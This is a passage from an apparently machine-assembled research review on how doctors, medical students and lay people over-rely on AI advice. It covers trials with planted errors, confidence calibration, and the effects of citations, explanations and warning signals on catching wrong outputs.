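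A detection rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used a strict automated audit to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A clinician who accepts an AI note with a few missing details may be applying the same standard that clinicians apply to their own notes.

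It is especially hard to agree on which details are important. Two leading language models that graded the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance until Fox and colleagues gave them a written grading guide. The clinicians in *CARE* highlighted about 33 source sentences per review as important and missing, but only 15% of these were omissions according to the study's reference labels. The clinicians also missed half of the omissions in those labels. Part of the gap between the clinicians and the labels may therefore be a disagreement about what a summary should contain.

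The senior radiologists' lead over their colleagues suggests that experience helps within a single study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study of skin diagnoses in which experienced primary care doctors also resisted wrong AI explanations better than medical students did. The doctors resisted less well when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which wrong suggestions from a simulated image-reading AI cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

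Individual reviewers can also differ widely in how many errors they find. The three clinicians in *CARE* found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions when they worked without warnings. A hospital that relies on one reviewer cannot assume that person will match a study's average.

### Whether people know when they have been misled

A missed error does less harm if the reader feels unsure, because an unsure doctor may look the answer up or ask a colleague. This works only if people's confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often they are right.

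*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to work without explanations, 37 to see correct AI explanations and 37 to see misleading ones. They wrote the misleading explanations to be plausible, often reasoning from accurate premises to a wrong conclusion.

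Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, gives these results:

| Group | Correct answers | Mean confidence (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanations | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanations | 9% | 1.92 |

Explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount whether the explanations were right or wrong. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they would not have been able to use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

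Among students given misleading explanations, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among students given no explanation. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong option.

The trial probably overstates the danger for a practising doctor. Questions of this type usually offer four or five options, so a score of 21% without explanations is about what guessing would produce. The students therefore had little knowledge to help them resist a bad explanation. Each explanation was also either entirely correct or entirely wrong, whereas real outputs often mix correct and incorrect statements.

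Students in the misleading group chose the promoted wrong option for about 64% of all answers. If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, that group should have scored far above 23%. Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good, but in this trial correct guidance did almost no good, which is puzzling. Students benefit from AI in other studies, so the imbalance may be specific to these questions and explanations.

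In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case after an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. The students with the weakest initial rankings improved most. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

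The ratings don't fully support that inference. A student whose ranking got worse after talking to the chatbot was right to call it influential. To find out whether students could tell good influence from bad, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the AI had made their rankings better or worse. The ratings do show that feeling you have learned something from the AI is no sign of improvement, since the students who got worse also reported strong influence.

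Doctors can also misjudge how reliable a tool is. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, doctors read medical histories and lists of possible diagnoses from an automated system. An exercise meant to calibrate their trust did not improve their diagnoses, and the doctors who did the exercise overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%.

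Biro's doctors had a more defensible opinion of their tool. After the test, 90% said they trusted it and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. This was a reasonable view of the average draft, since 14 of the 18 contained no planted error, but it did not help the doctors identify the four that did.

AI may raise professionals' confidence even when it doesn't change their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the output of an image-reading AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Because no group took a second look without AI, some of the added confidence may have come from reading the image twice.

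### What readers infer from a model's wording

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers call the probability of the chosen option the model's confidence. It provides some information about the model's reliability, but users normally never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers.

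The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first experiment, participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from very low to very high, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

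The researchers compared readers with models using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but readers' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

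Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the readers' scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.32 to 0.37, and the models' scores to a d′ of roughly 0.9 to 1.1. The general practice trainees, with a d′ of 0.39, were barely better at recognising GPT-4o's medical errors than these readers were at recognising errors outside their expertise. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that medical education gave the trainees little advantage on this task.

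Rejecting the model's answers did not make the readers more accurate either. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to give their own answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". They also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, but the extra text did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was, with no reliable difference between the two. This matters for professionals because the analyses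 they receive are often long.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty more accurately. But Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 still sometimes confidently stated answers it was unsure of. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models, and with readers who know the subject, to find out how large the gap is for professionals today.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements from the second experiment in which the wording was uncertain when the model's confidence was low and certain when it was high. In that subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, and a reader who learns that an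 answer is doubtful still has to find the right one elsewhere.

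## Trials of decisions made with faulty advice

A doctor who misses an error in an AI's diagnosis may still treat the patient correctly, because they had already settled on a different diagnosis. Some researchers therefore give professionals a mixture of right and wrong advice and score the diagnosis or treatment they choose, rather than whether they notice the errors.

Such experiments predate the use of language models in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with classifications supposedly made by an AI. The classifications were right on ten practice images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the classifications were right to 19.8% when they were wrong.

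### Planted errors in half of the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a similar test with a language model. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026.

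Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, use conventional sources or rely on their own judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the participating physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against them, for their top diagnosis and for proposing next steps. A participant could therefore lose points in several places because of one wrong suggestion.

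| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three must be twice the average. For the top diagnosis, that is a drop of about 29 points before adjustment.

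NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT could not have misled the others, so the drop among those who used it may have been closer to 40 points.

### How much of the gap is harm

Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. If unaided physicians would have scored about 73%, the errors only cancelled out the benefit of the advice. If they would have scored 85%, correct advice did not help and the errors caused the entire gap.

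Other trials give some idea of how much correct advice helps, but their results differ. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4, which gave them almost no benefit. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen), 70 clinicians used either a customised GPT-4 or their usual resources. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% without it.

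On the three faulty cases in Qazi's trial, the raw gap in reasoning scores would be about 23 points. If losing correct help lowers scores by seven to ten points, as Everett's results suggest, the remaining 13 to 16 points would be harm from the faulty advice. With Goh's figure, about 21 points would remain. The comparison is rough because the trials involved different physicians and cases, and advice that is always correct may raise scores more than either Everett's or Goh's trial found. Still, loss of help alone probably does not explain the gap.

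*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than diagnoses made without AI, while correct recommendations greatly improved their decisions.

Qazi's trial cannot show whether training protects doctors, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only trained physicians.

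*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure, whatever its source.

### Wrong labels and contrary evidence

The physicians in Qazi's study never learned whether their diagnoses were right. In practice, doctors often see what happens to their patients, and could in principle learn from this that a tool is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether they do in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026). They recruited self-described physicians through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed data from 105 participants in one experiment and 118 in another.

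Participants decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, participants learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI labels were simulated and came with no explanation, so the experiments did not test how doctors respond to text from a language model.

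The patients' labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
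|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels deprived some patients of a drug that worked. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive.

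Participants had some reason to keep believing the labels. A typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, even identical recovery rates in the two groups could not rule out a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. The researchers also did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they acknowledge that participants probably assumed it was sound.

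The participants' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where a typical participant treated about 35 patients, left 25 untreated, and saw the same share of each group recover. This evidence rules out a benefit of more than about 23 points, yet participants rated the drug 57 on average. In both experiments, their ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. They may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

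That mistake can occur without an AI. Vinas and colleagues earlier found the same pattern among lay people, in a study that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based. The newer experiments had no group without labels, so they did not measure how much better physicians would have learned on their own.

After seeing all 60 outcomes in the first experiment, participants rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint, even though its labels contained no information. The researchers did not find that participants who trusted the AI more were more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat, which is another sign that self-reports are a poor guide to reliance.

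### Decisions when the AI makes its own mistakes

Researchers can control the errors they plant, but a tool's own errors are more realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied a tool that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

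Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly decided in which consultations the doctor would see a tool's suggestions. In the others, the tool still generated suggestions, but the doctor could not see them. Doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the trial compares the tool with no help.

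Doctors submitted up to three diagnoses after each consultation. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was also correct more often with the tool (57.0% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer on average with the tool.

The hidden suggestions make this trial especially informative about over-reliance, because they show how often doctors would have agreed with the tool anyway:

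| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the tool's suggestion | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors made the same mistakes 40% of the time without seeing the suggestion, so counting all 29 times they matched a wrong suggestion on display as over-reliance would exaggerate the problem. The increase attributable to the display was about 17 percentage points, but the trial was too small to establish it firmly. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from a three-point decrease to a 37-point increase.

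Showing doctors a suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and by almost the same amount when it was wrong. The doctors seem to have become more willing to agree with the tool, but not much better at judging when they should. They still benefited overall because the tool was right more often than wrong, as with version B in the invented example of 100 diagnoses.

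The counts also give a rough estimate of how much wrong suggestions harmed the first diagnosis. If every diagnosis that matched a right suggestion was correct, doctors were right in about six of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion (12%), and in about 14 of the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden (30%). Cusacovich and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the numbers are small, but it suggests that wrong advice was worse for doctors than no advice.

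The tool seemed to raise accuracy most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to lower it by about eight points in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers ranked cases by how well doctors had done on them without the tool, so a case on which those doctors did badly by chance counted as hard and then appeared to benefit from AI. Even so, advice plausibly does more harm where doctors are already likely to be right.

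The way a tool presents its advice may affect how often doctors adopt its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 that included its uncorrected mistakes. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis, or a ranked list of five, were not clearly more accurate than those without AI.

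When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its ranked list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, and those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors less likely to consider other diagnoses.

These rates are based on very few distinct mistakes, because GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning. Among cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant advantage.

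### Who gains and who is misled

Less experienced doctors often gain the most from AI advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that non-specialists made the correct stroke treatment decision in 84.6% of cases with a language model's support and 60.0% without it. The improvement among expert specialists was not statistically significant, probably because they already did well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's output was biased, the less experienced physicians lost much of that gain.

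The contrast between doctors and the public is sharper. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnoses. According to Columbia DBMI, explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations improve lay people's overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

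The physicians' accuracy did not fall even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. This is the clearest exception to the other trials, and the reason is uncertain. Being able to look at the skin condition themselves does not seem to explain it, because Dratsch's radiologists could also look at the mammograms and many still followed the wrong classification. The physicians resisted the wrong advice partly because they had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer.

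*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the available trials and found that clinicians using AI did not always do better than AI alone. Documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. The trials used older models, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence highly uncertain.

### Whether planted errors are too frequent to be realistic

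Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the test images. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong this often, so the overall losses in these trials are poor predictions of what would happen in a clinic.

The copilot trial can illustrate how much a tool's error rate matters. On the rough estimates above, displaying a suggestion made the first diagnosis about 18 points more accurate when the suggestion was right and about 18 points less accurate when it was wrong. With effects of that size, a tool that was wrong half the time would not change doctors' average accuracy. A tool that was wrong 10% of the time would raise it by about 14 points, even though each wrong suggestion would still lower accuracy by about 18 points.

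This calculation assumes that doctors would treat each suggestion the same way whatever the error rate. They may not, because rare errors are easier to miss. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also sees this risk with reliable AI tools. A physician in Qazi's trial who noticed one planted error had good reason to doubt the next recommendation, but a doctor whose tool has been right for months gets no such warning. Trials with frequent errors may therefore overstate the total harm while understating the harm from each error.

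Planted errors also differ from real ones because a language model's own mistakes tend to fall on cases that doctors find hard too. In the copilot trial, doctors without the tool gave a correct first diagnosis in about 64% of the cases that the hidden AI got right, but in only about 30% of those it got wrong. When a model makes a real error, the doctor would often have been wrong anyway. An error planted in an easy case can mislead a doctor who would probably have been right, which makes wrong advice look more harmful than it usually is. A newer model's errors might do little damage if they occur only in very hard cases, but occasional mistakes on easy ones could do more.

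Trials with real patients could settle how much these differences matter, but few have looked for over-reliance. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers compared notes written by doctors who had PreA's help with notes written by doctors who did not. An automatic classifier could tell them apart little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

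The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis from PreA would still write a note much like any other. The notes would also look alike if doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have to identify the consultations in which PreA was wrong and check what the doctors decided.

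## Trials of citations, warnings and other aids to checking

Designers of AI tools have tried to help users catch wrong advice by making it easier to check or by prompting people to check it. A citation can save a doctor the search for evidence, and a warning can point to the statement that most needs checking. But an aid may simply make the AI more convincing, which can raise people's average accuracy while they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

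### Citations in a dermatology assistant

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites the passages it used for each answer. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and searches again with new terms if a language model rates the results insufficient. In the trial, Meta's 2025 model Llama-4 Scout wrote each answer from the ten best passages.

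The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with up to five passages, in which CORA had highlighted the relevant sentences. They marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own choice. The researchers expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. Checking therefore probably took less effort than in a clinic, where a citation often leads to a whole paper.

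Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. The counts also imply that CORA's answer was right in six of the 23 cases where physicians switched to a wrong answer, so incorrect advice can explain at most 17 of those switches.

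The physicians' view of the citations made a large difference to what they did when they and CORA disagreed:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
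| All disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, and in two of 25 (8%) when they saw no support. These groups are small, and the true rate when a citation seems to support the wrong answer could be anywhere from 47% to 83%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

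The cause of the gap is less certain, because the researchers did not randomise how well the citations supported the answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own choice may have read the passages more generously. If so, the passages seemed supportive partly because the physicians had been persuaded. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many misleading passages were on the right topic but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

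Physicians were right to take citations seriously, because CORA was correct in 84% of the disagreements where a citation seemed to support it and 67% of those where none did. They may have been too reluctant to switch when they saw no support. They ended up with the right answer in 40 of those 75 disagreements, but would have had it in 50 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. However, physicians are most likely to accept errors that come with convincing citations.

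The trial also cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Nor did any group reconsider the questions without AI, and some physicians might have corrected their answers just by thinking again. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, which was true of 45.5% of their question bank. A doctor with an unusual case may get weaker citations.

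### Whether the cited text supports the claim

Tools that search the literature now rarely cite works that do not exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. GPT-5 did much worse on an exam for orthopaedic trainees, fabricating or misrepresenting a third of its references, according to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*. These included some references for correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning.

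The evidence-support rates of 60% to 65% that Ashoo cites come from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read 97 reports of clinical trials and judged how far flaws in each trial might have biased its results. For each judgement, a search program then picked five passages from the report, and GPT-5 decided whether the passages supported the judgement. The rates don't measure how much medical advice is true, because the models did not advise on patients.

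When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, GPT-5's overall conclusions about bias always matched those of human reviewers. The passages supported only about 63% of these conclusions, so unsupported judgements were often right. Support also rose when the program supplied more passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. The rates are best treated as estimates of how often a reader with five passages could confirm a judgement. Even these estimates may be unreliable, because GPT-5 graded its own work as well as that of the other models.

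Exact quotations should make claims easier to confirm, because the reader doesn't have to open the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program compared each quotation with the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim.

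| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the three stronger models, nearly all quotations supported at least part of the claim. A hurried reader may not notice when part of a claim is unsupported, because the quotation is genuine and on the right subject. For example, a model might write that patients should start a drug and have a blood test after three months, but quote only the sentence about the drug, leaving the blood test unsupported.

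The last column gives the result of searching the same guideline sections for better quotations. Those sections contained most of the unsupported details, so Claude Opus 5's low score mainly reflects poorly chosen quotations rather than invented advice. In a summary of 40 claims, a reader would still have to search the source for about ten claims with GPT-5.4 and 25 with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may quote better.

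### Sources and explanations for general readers

A good citation helps only if people use it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher share of water. An AI called Theta also answered each one and was wrong on half. The researchers had prepared its responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. They varied whether participants saw an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

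| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points without reducing agreement with right ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, d′ rose from about −0.33 (worse than chance) with neither explanations nor links to 0.15 (barely better than chance) with links. The first value is negative because participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, as the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong.

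When Theta gave both an explanation and links, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither. They opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. A fluent explanation may make opening the source seem unnecessary.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. They also spent about twice as long on a question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants opened them. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a source for a wrong answer still agreed with the answer, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

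Links also affected people who did not read them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 reported rejecting answers without links. Rejecting those answers would help only if the tool gave links less often with wrong answers than with correct ones.

Explanations did help when they exposed the error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not control which answers had contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

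### Explanations of skin diagnoses

In their August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Xu and colleagues compared written explanations with other ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. Lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. All participants eventually saw its diagnosis, and some also saw a heatmap of the important areas, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, a model from 2023.

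| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the confidence score alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss. Explanations still gave better results on average than the score alone, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. Lay people accepted weak explanations as well as good ones, which is consistent with the explanations working by persuasion.

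The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without the patient's history. Their accuracy did not fall significantly when the AI was wrong, but this is weaker evidence of resistance to its errors than it seems. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much even if they had followed every wrong suggestion.

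Medical students doing the same task relied more on the AI than the physicians did, so experience probably reduced reliance somewhat. But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases the AI got right. Even if wrong suggestions had no effect, a physician with 11.5% accuracy who received two or three of them would have roughly a three-in-four chance of meeting that definition. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard the cases were.

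Written explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone did, but they seemed to improve calibration. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. Better calibration could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis without an explanation, though much of that gain may have come from better advice.

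### Accuracy ratings from other models

A tool can warn that an answer may be wrong instead of explaining the answer. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial with planted errors, tested such a warning in June 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial had 72 physicians and used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o, which they used in their first trial. Three other language models rated the advice, and one group of physicians saw the result as a traffic-light signal. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not see the signal (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

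In the group's first trial, faulty advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 points. A gain of 7.6 points would recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and the confidence interval allows for a much smaller gain. The traffic light also takes little effort to use, since physicians can see at a glance which advice to check first.

Physicians who see a red light still have to work out the right diagnosis, and they may miss an error they would have caught if a green light hadn't discouraged them from checking. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without traffic lights, physicians reject 40% of the wrong recommendations. With the lights, they reject 80% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 10% of those marked green.

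| Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations marked green | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 59 |
| 43 | 57 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 31 |

The lights help only if the rating models catch more than about 43% of the errors. Even when the models catch 70%, a physician lets through 90% of the errors that get a green light, compared with 60% of errors when there are no lights. The physician also has to avoid rejecting correct recommendations that the models mark red by mistake.

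Three raters protect less than they seem to if they make the same mistakes as the model they rate. The bias judgements in Liang and colleagues' study suggest this can happen. On questions about departures from a trial's planned treatment, the three OpenAI models matched the human reviewers' answers exactly only about half the time, but agreed closely with each other. Raters from other companies might share fewer mistakes. A hospital could measure this by collecting known errors from its own tool and counting how many the raters mark green.

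CORA's citations come closest to testing false reassurance. A citation that seems to support a wrong answer works much like a green light on one, and physicians kept their own right answer in only eight of 23 such cases. A trial of traffic lights would need to report cases of false reassurance separately, because an overall gain of 7.6 points can occur despite serious harm in a few of them.

### Making people think before they accept

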